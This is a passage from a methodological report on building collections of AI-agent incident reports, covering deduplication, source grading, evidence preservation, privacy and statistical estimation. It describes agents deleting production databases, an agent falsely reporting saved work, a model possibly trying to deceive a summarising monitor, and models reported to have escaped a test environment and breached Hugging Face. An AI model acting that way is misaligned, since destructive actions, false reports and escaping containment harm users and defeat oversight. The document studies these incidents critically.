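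Bordoloi has a stronger objection to the word "scheming", which is that an agent may delete files because it misunderstood an instruction, lost track of the context or had unclear permissions. The paper largely concedes this, calling the boundary between following instructions badly and pursuing different goals "inherently blurred". Al Hasan and Biswas also use a loaded word, "deception", but they define it as an agent claiming to have done something without evidence that it did, whatever the reason. A collection should also describe behaviour without assuming a motive, for example by recording that an agent reported saving a file it had not saved.

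I accept that well-documented complaints about agents on X increased sharply between October and March, but the study doesn't show that a typical agent became more likely to misbehave.

### Fake, staged and misunderstood posts

Moltbook shows how easily people can be misled about who wrote a post. According to Business Today (2026), the site claimed more than 1.7 million agents, and their posts about machine consciousness and invented belief systems attracted wide attention. Fortune (2026) reported that the security company Wiz found only 17,000 people behind 1.5 million of the accounts, and no checks to tell AI from simple scripts. NDTV's *Are Moltbook's AI Agents Truly Autonomous?* adds that anyone with an API key (a password for programs) could reportedly post directly, so a person's words could appear as an agent's.

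Some of the most widely shared screenshots showed agents apparently planning to communicate in private. A separate Fortune article (2026) reports that a researcher traced two of them to people marketing AI messaging apps and found that a third showed a post that didn't exist. The X study was collecting posts that mentioned Moltbook in the same weeks. Its scoring model could reject obvious advertising, but it received only the post and its images, so it couldn't check whether a post shown in a screenshot existed. The paper doesn't say whether any Moltbook posts are among the 698.

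Screenshots are easy to edit. The X researchers consider links to shared conversations much more reliable, because the chatbot's own site displays the text. But a link proves only that the chatbot produced the text, not that a file really disappeared, for example. Shared links are also often unavailable for coding agents, which can do the most damage, because many of them run in a command line, where the usual evidence is a screenshot.

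A genuine screenshot can mislead if it leaves out the user's instructions, an omission Al Hasan and Biswas found to be common on GitHub. The X study presents one image as possible evidence that Claude's reasoning tried to deceive a second model that summarizes it. In the image, the summarizing model declines to process hidden, encoded text. Without the rest of the conversation, nobody can tell whether the user put that text there. The researchers say they can't verify the image.

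Users can also read a motive into an ordinary error or piece of advice. One user asked an agent about the design of a computer system, and it recommended a design that gave the AI a central role. When challenged, it "admitted" to a "control bias", and the paper lists the case under power-seeking. The recommendation may just have been poor advice. An admission made under questioning is weak evidence, as is the Replit agent's explanation that it had panicked.

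An ordinary error can still be an incident. Google's coding tool Antigravity reportedly misread a request to clear a cache and deleted everything on a user's D: drive, including years of photographs. Nothing suggests that the tool was hiding anything. Collectors who record harm separately from motive can include this case without deciding whether the tool was scheming.

Some posts on X only share a news story rather than report something the user experienced. The X study, for example, includes the outage at Amazon Web Services, which became known through the press. Collectors should follow such posts to the article and not count them as community reports.

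### What to check and what to ask

| Possible problem | What to check | What to ask the poster |
|---|---|---|
| Edited screenshot | A shared link, a session log, or traces such as code changes and bills | Can you send the log, with passwords and names removed? |
| Missing prompt | Earlier messages and the agent's instruction files | What exactly did you ask for, and what standing instructions did the agent have? |
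| Joke or advertisement | The account's profile and its other posts | Do you work for a company that sells a related product? |
| Person posing as an agent, or a staged event | Whether the original post exists, and whether people can post there directly | Who controls the account, and did anyone tell the agent what to write? |
| Report written by an agent | Whether a person saw the damage | Did you check this yourself, and how? |
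| Ordinary error | The tool's manual, its permission settings and any replies from its makers | Which actions could the agent take without asking you? |
| Someone else's story | Earlier posts with the same details | Did this happen to you, and on what date? |

Traces outside the conversation are the most useful evidence, because the poster can't easily change them. For example, the X study accepted one report without a transcript, in which an agent had published malicious packages to npm, a public registry of JavaScript code. The study relied on what looked like a genuine email exchange with a malware expert, but a collector could also check the registry's records for the packages.

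On GitHub, a reply from the tool's maintainers may confirm the fault or explain it. A label such as "duplicate" can lead to reports from other users with the same problem. A closed issue may still describe a real fault, since maintainers may close issues that they have fixed or don't intend to fix.

Collectors should ask the poster neutral questions. "What did the agent report, and what did you find?" is better than "Did the agent lie?", which leads the poster to guess at a motive. Collectors should also ask which product, model and model version the poster was using, whether they recovered what they had lost, and whether they agree to be quoted. If the poster doesn't answer, the record can stay in the collection at low confidence, with the unanswered points marked "unknown".

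### Privacy and deleted posts

People who post about an agent's failure may not expect to end up in a research database. The X researchers reasoned that these users posted publicly to draw their peers' attention to the behavior. They removed usernames, display names and user IDs before looking at the posts, and used only language models that don't keep the material for training.

These precautions protect users less than they appear to, because the paper gives the number of each example post and links to it. Anyone who follows a link can see who wrote the post, unless the user has deleted it. One of the examples concerns adult content in a user's files. Al Hasan and Biswas also link to GitHub issues, where the reporter's username is visible, and quote them word for word. Even without a link, searching for an exact quotation will often reveal who wrote it.

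This conflicts with the rule that every record needs a source and a quotation. A reasonable compromise is to keep the link, quotation and screenshot in a restricted file for reviewers, and publish only a paraphrase with the product, the date, the agent's actions and the harm. Companies and people who speak publicly for them need less protection. Lemkin, for example, discussed the Replit deletion publicly under his own name.

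Collectors should check screenshots before storing them, because they can contain customers' names, an employer's code or working passwords. If a password or access key is visible, the collector should warn the poster privately and remove the secret from the saved copy.

Data protection law in the EU and the UK can apply to personal information even when the person has made it public. Platforms also set their own terms for automated collection and for posts that users later delete. These terms change, so collectors need to read the current version before they start and keep a dated copy.

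Neither study explains what happens to its data when a user deletes a post. Maintainers of a collection should check its links before each release and remove the text and images of any posts that users have deleted. They can usually keep a short anonymous entry with the month, product and type of failure, marked "source withdrawn", if the law and the platform's terms allow it. Deletion isn't evidence that the report was false, since the user may have been embarrassed or an employer may have objected. Maintainers should publish totals with and without these entries, so that readers can see how much the totals depend on posts nobody can check anymore.

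## Merging duplicates and cross-checking an account

A collector who searches advisories, CVE records, the press and users' posts will find many events more than once. Kumar and colleagues searched 17 source channels for AIR, including incident databases, security advisories, researchers' disclosures, threat intelligence, court records and the press. They found 602 candidates and merged 115 duplicates into other entries, which left the registry's 487 records. Without merging, AIR would have had 24 percent more records but covered no more events. The 52 leads in quarantine were apparently never among the 602, since the merged duplicates account for the whole difference between 602 and 487.

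### Deciding that two reports describe one event

Comparing every candidate with every other would have meant reading 180,901 pairs. Kumar and colleagues instead looked for exact identifiers, shared sources or quotations, matching vendors and dates, and similar titles. The curator then decided whether to accept each proposed match.

The PocketOS case is a good test of these signs. PocketOS is a small company that makes software for car rental firms to manage their bookings. On Friday 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database, which was stored with the cloud provider Railway. PocketOS's founder described the deletion on X the next day (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*), and Railway responded on its blog (Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*).

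A matching exact identifier is the strongest sign that two reports describe the same incident. Both posts print the command that deleted the data, including the first characters of the storage volume's ID. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's help forum, another customer asks to get back a volume deleted on 13 April. The provider is the same, the API function appears to be the same, and the dates are 11 days apart, but the volume ID is different, so this was a separate event. A shared CVE identifier shows only that two reports concern the same flaw, which attackers can use against many victims.

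Shared quotations work well for identifying press reports of the same incident. Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing* and NDTV's *Startup Founder Claims Claude AI Agent Wiped Company's Database* (2026) both repeat Crane's statement that the agent acted "entirely on its own initiative". However, Crane's post also lists older complaints about Cursor, including one about a deleted dissertation. An article about the dissertation might cite his post too, and software that matches reports by their cited sources would then propose merging two unrelated losses.

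Matching reports by vendor and date requires some tolerance. Cybersecurity News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) dates the deletion to "Friday, April 25", but that Friday was the 24th. Vendors are harder to match because reports can name Cursor, Anthropic, Railway or all three. A later retelling, *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026), says the agent found an AWS key, although Crane and Railway both describe a Railway token. Matching on the cloud provider would therefore record Smith's version as a separate incident at Amazon. It is safer to match on the victim's name when a report gives it, and to allow a few days' difference in the date.

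Similar titles are the weakest sign that two reports describe the same incident. Comparing text can catch the many headlines about "9 seconds", but it also matches unrelated events. The AI Incident Database's page for the PocketOS case, *Incident 1469*, lists as "similar incidents" an unbalanced video game, a security robot that drowned in a fountain and the 2016 theft from a cryptocurrency fund called The DAO.

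Whoever decides whether two reports describe the same incident should compare the victim, the system, the time and the damage. If one of these differs, either a report is wrong or there was a second incident, and the earliest source will often show which. If it doesn't, the collector can keep two records marked "possible duplicate" and give the total with and without the extra record.

Reviewing every proposed link, as AIR's curator did, catches wrong merges but misses duplicates that were never proposed as links. To find those, a collector can sort the finished records by victim, then by product and month, and compare neighboring records.

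Merging should not throw anything away. AIR keeps a list of which candidate went into which record, so that others can check or undo a merge. The AI Incident Database attaches its three press reports on PocketOS to one record, where readers can compare them. It also groups "variants", which are similar cases with the same causes, harms and AI system, under the first reported incident. A second company that lost its database in the same way might therefore not add to the number of incidents.

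### One intrusion in six records

The OECD's automated monitor shows what happens when software makes these decisions alone. It has at least six records of the intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026:

- 20 July: OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026), based on news from before OpenAI named its models
- 21 July: OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), after OpenAI had done so
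- 25 July: OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026), with the correct dates of 11 to 13 July
- 26 July: OECD's *Rogue AI System Hacks Startup, Triggering 'Skynet Day' Fears* (2026), which wrongly places the intrusion on 22 July
- 28 July: OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026), which adds four more platforms
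- 28 July: OECD's *OpenAI Rogue AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face and Modal Labs Customer* (2026), which adds a customer's account at Modal Labs

Counting these as separate events gives a total that is five too high. The split could have arisen because the earliest summary names no developer, and the "Skynet" one has the wrong date and a title that doesn't mention Hugging Face. A rule that counts victims might justify separate records for the newly reported ones, but then each record should cover one victim, and none should repeat the intrusion at Hugging Face. The AI Incident Database has a single record, to which its editors have added dated notes on the disclosure, OpenAI's attribution, and a reconstruction that outside researchers published in September.

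The monitor also makes the opposite mistake of combining separate events in one record. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) is a single record of losses that several developers reported. If there were four losses, a count of events should have four records for them and one for Hugging Face, five in total. The monitor has seven, six for Hugging Face and one for the losses. Because the total is only two too high, a reader who checked nothing else could easily miss that the ratio of hacking records to deletion records is six to one when it should be one to four.

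OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) is a different kind of wrong merge, because it records the Loss of Control Observatory's count of more than 300 incidents in July as a single incident. Like the "tens of thousands" that Axios reported, this total is only a lead until someone obtains the list of cases.

### The PocketOS case, claim by claim

After gathering the reports, the collector should judge each claim separately, because even an honest witness knows some parts of a story better than others. Crane could see his instructions to the agent, its replies and the missing data, while Railway could see what its servers had done. Cursor or Anthropic might have had records of the session, but Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) and The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup’s Entire Database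 in 9 Seconds* found no public statement from either company. That leaves two independent sources, Crane and Railway.

| Claim | Crane, 25 April | Abdelwahab, for Railway | Press | Independent sources | Changed later? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The live database was deleted | Yes | Yes | Repeats Crane | Two | No |
| The backups were deleted too | Yes, all those on the volume | They looked unavailable; Railway also had off-site copies | Repeats Crane, later Railway | Two for the loss of access, one for erasure | Yes |
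| One API call did it | Yes, with the command | Yes, with the same command | Repeats Crane | Two | No |
| It took nine seconds | Yes | No figure | Repeats Crane | One | No |
| An agent made the call | Yes | Yes, without evidence | Repeats Crane | One | No |
| The agent acted on its own initiative | Yes | Yes, without evidence | Repeats Crane, with some doubts | One | No |
| The data were lost for good | Three months of bookings "gone", recovery uncertain | No, all recovered | Mostly reports the recovery; one outlet reports a remaining gap | None; both now report a recovery | Yes |

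At least eight outlets covered the case, but none adds an independent source for any of these claims. The AI Incident Database has a copy of Tom's Hardware's first report, which quotes Crane's post at length, and the later articles draw on his post and Railway's.

Railway is a second source for the deletion but probably not for the agent's part in it. Abdelwahab writes that the API treated the request like any command from a developer or an automated script. The printed command contains a valid token and nothing that identifies an agent. He doesn't explain how Railway knew that an agent had sent it, or that nobody had told the agent to delete anything. Only people on Crane's side could see the agent's instructions, so Railway most likely took both points from Crane's post.

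The nine-second figure made the headlines, but Crane is its only source. He says the API call itself took nine seconds, but doesn't explain how he measured it. Logs from Cursor and Railway could confirm the figure, though someone would first have to check that the two systems' clocks agreed. Pustozerova and colleagues list inconsistent clocks among the problems in reconstructing an agent's actions across several systems.

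The claim about lost data changed most. By 25 April Crane had restored a three-month-old backup and was helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. He wrote that the newer bookings were gone, but that Railway couldn't yet tell him whether it could recover them. His pessimism was reasonable, because a Railway employee had said in the forum thread about the 13 April deletion that deleting a volume through the API was immediate and permanent.

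On 27 April Crane posted that Railway's chief executive had told him the data were back. In its list of product changes for 1 May, Railway (2026) still described the old API deletions as having "no recovery path". The two accounts are consistent if that phrase means that customers couldn't restore the data themselves, while Railway could use its off-site copies. A product's documentation is good evidence of how a function is supposed to work, but it can't establish what happened to one customer's data.

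Some retellings of Crane's post also contain invented details. The summary in OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) describes a "30-hour outage", but Crane's 30 hours were the time since the deletion that he had gone without an answer from Railway about recovery. He wrote in the same post that his customers were working again, though with gaps in their data.

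### Why the agent's "confession" is weak evidence

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, and published the answer as a written confession. The agent replied that it had guessed, without checking, that the deletion would affect only staging, the test copy of the system. It also wrote that it had violated every principle it had been given. Darren Guccione, head of the security company Keeper Security, called this explanation "revealing" in ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took*, and treated it as an account of what had gone wrong. But Futurism warned that Crane's story is not wholly reliable because it depends so heavily on the AI's own diagnosis.

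A language model generates an explanation like this after the event, from the text in its context, which would normally include the commands, their results, the standing instructions and the user's question. It has no separate memory of why it chose the command. When a user demands an explanation for a disastrous deletion, the model is likely to say it was careless, whatever the real cause was. A different question might have produced a different reason, and Crane doesn't give the exact wording of his question.

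The rule the agent quoted in its confession forbids destructive commands in Git, the version-control program, such as overwriting a project's shared history. Deleting a Railway volume isn't a Git command, so the agent confessed to breaking a rule that didn't literally cover what it did, though it had arguably ignored the rule's purpose.

The confession is still of some use. Crane says the rules it mentions match Cursor's documentation and his own project's instructions, which a collector could ask to see. A collector could also use it to decide what to look for in the session log, such as whether the agent wrote anything about staging before it sent the command. Text written before the deletion would be better evidence than text written afterwards, although even a model's reasoning at the time may not reflect what determined its choice.

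A collection should separate what Crane knows firsthand from what he learned through the agent's messages. He can testify that he didn't ask for a deletion, but he has only those messages as evidence that the agent "decided" on one to fix a login problem. The collection should put the agent's confession in a separate field, labeled as an explanation generated after the event, and leave the cause as "unknown".

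### Grading the source and the statement separately

Intelligence services have long had a notation for this kind of judgment. The Admiralty code, named after the British naval ministry and now used by NATO, gives the source a letter and the statement a number:

| Letter | Reliability of the source | Number | Credibility of the statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
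| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | 6 | Truth cannot be judged |

The two grades are supposed to be independent. A usually reliable company can make an improbable statement (B5), and a stranger's claim can be confirmed (F1). In practice, people tend to choose matching pairs such as B2 and C3 because they believe sources they trust, which defeats the purpose of having two grades. It helps to grade the statement first, with the source's name hidden if possible.

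The code has other weaknesses. It doesn't attach numbers to its words, so two curators may grade the same source differently, one choosing "usually" and the other "fairly". Ten copies of one post can look like confirmation to someone who hasn't traced them. F and 6 come at the bottom of the scales but mean "no basis for a judgment", so a program that sorts records by grade will rank an unknown source below one known to be unreliable. Most people who report an agent's failure have never reported one before, so they get an F however good their evidence is.

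A single letter grade also doesn't reflect what a source was able to know, so it makes sense for incident collections to grade each source separately by subject. Railway might get a B for what its servers did, since it holds the records and admitted faults in its own product, but it should get an F for the agent's intentions. Crane starts with an F and moves up to a C after Railway has confirmed the parts of his account that it could check and he has announced the recovery himself, even though it weakened his complaint.

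On that basis, a curator could grade the main claims as follows, using the letter of the best source for each:

| Claim | On 25 April | After Railway's account | Reason for the later grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| The live database was deleted | F2 | B1 | Railway confirmed it |
| One API call did it | F2 | B1 | Railway confirmed that its API had carried out the command |
| It took nine seconds | F3 | C3 | Only Crane gives the figure, and he doesn't explain how he measured it |
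| An agent made the call | F2 | C2 | Crane had access to the session, but outsiders haven't seen the log |
| Nobody had asked for a deletion | F3 | C3 | Only Crane's side could know, and he has an interest in the answer |
| The agent guessed that only staging would be affected | F6 | F6 | The only source is the agent's later explanation |
| The data were lost for good | F3 | C5 | Railway and Crane both reported a recovery |

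Another curator might well choose C2 where this table has C3, so the written reasons are more useful than the grades. Curators with time for only one should record the reasons.

### Saving the evidence

A grade is worth little if the page behind it has changed or disappeared. The Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations, which the UN Human Rights Office and the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley launched in 2020, sets out how to collect and keep online material. Its authors wrote it for people who investigate war crimes and human rights abuses, but its rules suit incident collections too. For each item, an investigator should save:

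- the exact web address
- the page's source code
- an image of the full page, with the date and time
- any pictures, videos or other files on the page, together with their metadata (embedded information such as the time of creation)
- the context, such as the account that posted it and the replies
- who collected it, when, and with what equipment and account
- a hash, which is a short code calculated from the file

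Changing even one character of a file changes its hash, so a matching hash shows that nobody has altered the copy since the investigator made it. It doesn't show that the page was truthful or that a screenshot on it was real. The protocol also calls for keeping an untouched original, using separate working copies for analysis, and logging everyone who has handled the material.

Rentry, a site where anyone can publish text, has a copy of Crane's post with a publication time of 16:54 UTC on 26 April. The copy preserves his claims as they stood before he announced the recovery on the 27th, but an unknown person made it, and it lacks the replies that surrounded the post on X. A collector should save the original from X, using the address in the AI Incident Database's record, and keep the copy as a backup.

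Most collections don't need a full log of who handled each file, unless they expect their records to be used in court. Crane wrote that he had contacted lawyers, so a log might have been worth keeping in his case. A small team can manage with the address, a full-page image, the saved page, the time, the collector's name and the hash. Kumar and colleagues avoid reprinting whole articles in AIR by publishing only short excerpts and links, but readers can't check an excerpt in context once the original page is gone.

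### Which source to ask for which fact

A company can be the best source for one question and a poor one for the next.

| Question | Best source | PocketOS | Poor substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did it happen? | The victim, together with whoever ran the affected system | Crane and Railway agree | Many articles based on one post |
| Was it an agent? | The session log, from the user or the tool's maker | Crane's word, no published log | A server log that shows only a valid token |
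| Which version? | The operator's settings or the developer's records; for a flaw, the advisory | Claude Opus 4.6, but no version of Cursor | The product's name in a headline |
| What harm? | The victim, asked again after any recovery | Days of disruption and manual work; data reportedly restored | The victim's first post, or a severity score |
| Why? | An investigator with the logs from before the event and access to the people and systems involved | Unknown | The agent's explanation afterwards |

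### When accounts conflict

Two accounts that seem to conflict may describe different times. Crane said that bookings were gone, and Railway said that it had recovered everything. Both statements could have been accurate when written. A record should date each statement before anyone decides that one of them is false.

Newer stories sometimes repeat old details. The Deep Dive reports that Railway restored the data within an hour on Sunday evening, but also that a three-month gap remains between PocketOS's last external backup and the deletion. Crane had described that gap while he was working from his old backup, so the article probably combined his first post with the later news. But the recovery may also have been incomplete. The message Crane quoted on 27 April came from Railway's chief executive, who had good reason to present the recovery as a success. Until Crane confirms that nothing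 is missing, the record should read "recovered, according to Railway; completeness disputed".

Other conflicts come from how people describe the same facts. Crane complained that every Railway token gave access to everything. Abdelwahab replied that users could limit a token to a workspace, a project or an environment, but conceded that the token creation process made the broadest one the easiest to get. A collector can check an archived copy of Railway's documentation to see which tokens it offered in April. That won't fully settle the argument, because Crane wanted a token that could only manage web domains, and a token limited to one project could presumably still have deleted that project's data.

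When accounts conflict, it is better to consider who had access to the fact and what they stood to gain than to count articles, since the account with the most articles may only be the oldest. For example, Railway's admission that its API lacked a safeguard is more convincing than its promise in the same post that an agent can't "go rogue" through its new MCP server, because Railway wants people to use that server. If neither account is clearly better, the record should give both, with their sources, and mark the point as disputed.

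Some disagreements may never be resolved. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that people involved in an agent incident can experience it so differently that no single account covers what happened. This applies more to intentions and blame than to facts such as whether a database still existed at a given time.

### When to revise a record

A record needs another look when a victim recovers something or discovers more damage, when someone identifies the system responsible, when a source corrects or withdraws its account, or when a previously silent organization makes a statement. Collectors won't notice all of these changes by chance, so they could recheck each new record after a week and after a month, and recheck every record with a disputed or unknown cause before each release of the collection.

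The AI Incident Database's description of the PocketOS incident includes the recovery, but the summary in the OECD's monitor still described deleted backups and "significant data loss" in November 2026, almost seven months after Crane announced that the data were back. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) likewise refers to "permanent data loss" in the software's explanation, although Jason Lemkin had restored his data within days.

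As with the Replit deletion, the PocketOS incident still counts as realized harm despite the recovery. Customers arrived at car rental firms on Saturday morning, and the firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping to reconstruct them. The recovery should change only the description of the harm, from permanent to temporary loss.

Each revision should have a date, a reason and a link to the new evidence, and the old version should remain available. AIR's identifiers are permanent, and Kumar and colleagues never reuse one for a different record. When a collector merges two records of the same event, the retired identifier should therefore redirect to the surviving record, so that people following an old citation can still find the case.

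People named in a record also need a way to object. Kumar and colleagues planned a correction process independent of their employer, but it was not yet running when they closed the catalog for their paper. A small collection can start with an email address and a public list of corrections.

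## Drawing numbers from a collection

People usually first want to know what share of the incidents in a finished collection caused harm. In AIR, the share is 184 of 487 records, or 38 percent. It depends mostly on which sources the collectors searched, so it is weak evidence of how dangerous agents are.

### How the mix of sources produces the result

The share of AIR records that involved realized harm differs greatly between two kinds of record. Of the 202 records of events in use, meaning attacks in the wild and failures without an attacker, 179 (89 percent) involved realized harm. Of the other 285, which are research demonstrations and flaws that researchers or vendors disclosed, 5 (2 percent) did. The overall rate of 38 percent is the average of these two rates, weighted by the number of records of each kind.

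Other collectors could find the same two rates and still report a very different total:

| Disclosed flaws and demonstrations, as a share of the collection | Overall share with realized harm |
|---|---|
| 20% | 71% |
| 50% | 45% |
| 59% (AIR) | 38% |
| 80% | 19% |

Someone who mainly reads the press might be near the top of this table, and someone who mainly reads advisories near the bottom. The mix can also change over time. If AI tools help researchers find many more flaws next year, the share of entries that involve harm will fall even if agents hurt just as many people.

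Kumar and colleagues tested how much their result depends on such choices. Their main population is the 336 records of generative systems whose agent acted, and 24 percent of these involve realized harm. A standard 95 percent confidence interval runs from 20 to 29 percent, but it is calculated as if every record were independent. Records from the same website are not independent, because a researcher who publishes demonstrations will supply dozens of records without harm.

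They therefore grouped the records by source host, the website that carries each record's first source. They then drew whole groups at random, with some groups appearing several times and others not at all, and recalculated the share. Repeating this 10,000 times gave an interval of 15 to 38 percent, about two and a half times as wide as the standard one. This interval may still be too narrow, because one research team can publish on several websites.

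Leaving out large hosts changes the result further:

| Records included | With realized harm | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All 336 | 81 | 24% |
| Without the largest host | 81 of 261 | 31% |
| Without the ten largest hosts | 67 of 166 | 40% |

The ten largest hosts supplied 170 records, of which only 14 involved harm. Leaving out those hosts removes many demonstrations, which changes the mix again, so 40 percent isn't necessarily the correct figure.

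Doubtful labels also affect the share of records with harm. That share is 33 percent among all 380 records in which the agent acted, including self-driving vehicles and robots, but it could be anywhere from 27 to 42 percent depending on how one classifies the cases where the agent's role is debatable.

None of these ranges accounts for unpublished events, so the 24 percent is not the probability that an agent or a newly found flaw will cause harm.

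### Why harm appears to rise with autonomy

In AIR's main population, the share of records with realized harm rises from 8 percent for assistants to 54 percent for fully autonomous agents. A reader could easily conclude that giving an agent more freedom makes it several times more dangerous. Splitting the records by kind suggests a different explanation:

| Level of autonomy | Records | Share with harm | Share that are events in use | Harm among events in use | Harm among flaws and demonstrations |
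|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 83 | 8% | 8% | 6 of 7 | 1 of 76 |
| Approval-gated copilot | 25 | 8% | 8% | 2 of 2 | 0 of 23 |
| Semi-autonomous | 169 | 24% | 31% | 40 of 52 | 0 of 117 |
| Fully autonomous | 59 | 54% | 56% | 30 of 33 | 2 of 26 |

The share of records with harm closely follows the share that describe events in use. Most records about assistants describe what researchers showed to be possible, while most records about fully autonomous agents describe events in use. Among only the events in use, harm is common at every level of autonomy and doesn't rise steadily with it.

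Kumar and colleagues also recalculated the shares for the full catalog as if every level of autonomy had the same mix of sources. The steep rise disappeared, with shares of 42 percent for assistants, 41 for approval-gated copilots, 34 for semi-autonomous systems and 45 for fully autonomous ones. But the figure for approval-gated copilots depends on very few events in use, so we can't tell from it whether asking for approval protects anyone.

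The way AIR rates autonomy may add to the pattern. The rating depends on how the agent behaved in the event, so the act that causes the harm can also raise the rating. For example, a coding agent that deletes a database without asking gets a higher rating than it would have if it had waited for permission.

Autonomy may still increase the danger, since an agent that needs no approval has more opportunities to do damage. To measure the effect, someone would have to give the same agent the same tasks with and without an approval step, and count every run, including those in which nothing went wrong.

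### Recent months look too quiet

Charts that plot incidents by the date they happened undercount recent ones, because many are reported late. In Manifold's ledger, 19 of the 43 incidents with usable dates took more than 100 days to become public. If that is typical, such a chart will lack at least 44 percent of the incidents from the last 100 days. It will show a recent decline even if agents fail as often as before.

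Charting incidents by date of publication avoids the false decline but can create a false surge. Anthropic's three break-ins, for example, would all appear under July 2026, although the earliest happened in April.

Epidemiologists have the same difficulty, since a case can reach the national count weeks after the patient fell ill. They look at how earlier counts grew as late reports came in, and assume the newest counts will grow the same way. This is called nowcasting, because it estimates the present from incomplete data.

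The following numbers are invented. They show how many incidents from each month had become public by the end of April, in a world where every incident comes out within four months:

| Month of the incident | Public after 1 month | After 2 months | After 3 months | After 4 months | Estimated final total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 4 | 10 | 16 | 20 | 20 |
| February | 4 | 10 | 16 | | 20 |
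| March | 4 | 10 | | | 20 |
| April | 6 | | | | 30 |

The latest monthly counts are 20, 16, 10 and 6, but April, the month with 6, may have been the worst of the four. Earlier counts grew 2.5-fold in the second month after the incident, 1.6-fold in the third and 1.25-fold in the fourth. Multiplying April's 6 by all three factors gives an estimate of 30. This estimate is fragile, because it would drop to 25 if just one of the six reports turned out to be a duplicate.

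To use this method for agent incidents, a collector would need the date of each event and the date of its first public report. If the collection adds records slowly, the collector would also need the date each one was added, because the backlog delays the count further. The collector would also need enough records to measure the usual delay. Manifold's 43 dated incidents span about 15 months, or roughly three a month, so a single late disclosure could change the estimate considerably.

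The method also assumes that delays stay much the same, which is doubtful here. OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face intrusion prompted Anthropic to review its old tests, and incidents that might have stayed hidden for years came out within days. Disclosing incidents in batches causes a related problem, because counting Anthropic's three incidents as three independent delays will make the estimates seem more certain than they should.

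Sean McGregor, who heads the Responsible AI Collaborative, the organization behind the AI Incident Database, spoke about nowcasting AI incidents at a NIST workshop in May. In that talk, *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, McGregor (2026) concluded that nowcasting is possible "but also super hard". He was discussing AI incidents in general, and agent failures will probably be harder to nowcast because they are a smaller and newer group.

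Even a good correction covers only incidents that will eventually become public. A simple precaution is to shade the most recent months of a chart and mark them as incomplete. For Manifold, that would be at least the last 100 days.

### Estimating what nobody has found

Capture–recapture is a way to estimate how many events are missing from every list. Biologists developed it to count animals. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back and later catch some more. If a third of the second catch is marked, the first catch probably contained about a third of all the fish.

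An incident that appears on both lists is like a marked fish caught again. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one team finds 60 incidents, another finds 40, and 20 are on both lists. The second team found 20 of the first team's 60, or one in three. If it also found one in three of all incidents, then its 40 are a third of the total, and the total is 120. The formula multiplies the sizes of the two lists and divides by the overlap, or 60 × 40 ÷ 20. Together the teams found 80 different incidents, so about 40 are on neither list.

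The calculation assumes that the two teams searched independently, which is rarely true of AI incident databases. Suppose the second team copies ten more incidents from the first team's list. It now has 50 incidents, of which 30 are on both lists, and the estimate falls to 100, although the true number of incidents hasn't changed. If it copies the entire list, the estimate falls to 80 and there appear to be no unseen incidents. Comparing the MIT tracker with the AI Incident Database would wrongly suggest that no incidents are missing, because the database is the tracker's source.

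Lists can overlap too much even without copying. Every collector is likely to hear about a dramatic failure at a famous company, while none may hear about a small company's lost files. The shared incidents make both searches look more thorough than they were, so the estimate is again too low.

Other mistakes push the estimate up. If the teams fail to recognize 5 of the 20 shared incidents because the reports use different names or dates, the overlap shrinks to 15 and the estimate rises to 160. Lists built for different purposes also overlap too little. A list built from CVE records would include EchoLeak, while one built from press reports would include the Replit deletion, and the small overlap would lead to a very large estimate of unseen events. Both lists therefore need to use the same inclusion rule and cover the same period.

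Some events have no chance of appearing on any list, so the estimate misses them. If companies had kept another 200 failures secret in the invented example, the true total would be 320, but the estimate would still be 120. Statisticians can use three or more lists to allow for some of the copying and overlap, but extra lists don't help with these hidden events.

Kumar and colleagues rule out using AIR's 115 merged duplicates for such an estimate, because their 17 source channels overlap and are not random samples. Two new teams could make a better estimate by searching separately with the same written rule and comparing their lists only at the end. They could then estimate how many public incidents they had both missed, though not how many failures had occurred, and this would help them decide whether to keep searching.

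### The missing denominator, and what aviation learned

A failure rate needs a denominator, the number of times the failure could have happened. Aviation safety analysts divide accidents by departures, passengers or flight hours, according to the National Research Council's *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009). For agents, the denominator could be the number of completed tasks or, for deleted databases, the number of commands that agents sent to live systems. Developers and operators have some of these figures, but a collection of public incidents doesn't contain them.

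The number of incidents can rise even as the rate falls, so a count needs a denominator, such as the number of tasks agents performed. McGregor gives the example of self-driving cars, which are becoming safer per mile as they spread. If agents cause 10 losses in a million tasks one year and 20 in four million the next, losses have doubled but the rate has halved. The 4.9-fold rise in reports on X also lacks a denominator.

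Aviation also collects voluntary reports. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others can report unsafe situations in confidence to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) encourages reporting by waiving some penalties for people who report promptly. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* gives a total of more than two million reports between 1976 and 2023, far more than any collection of agent incidents holds.

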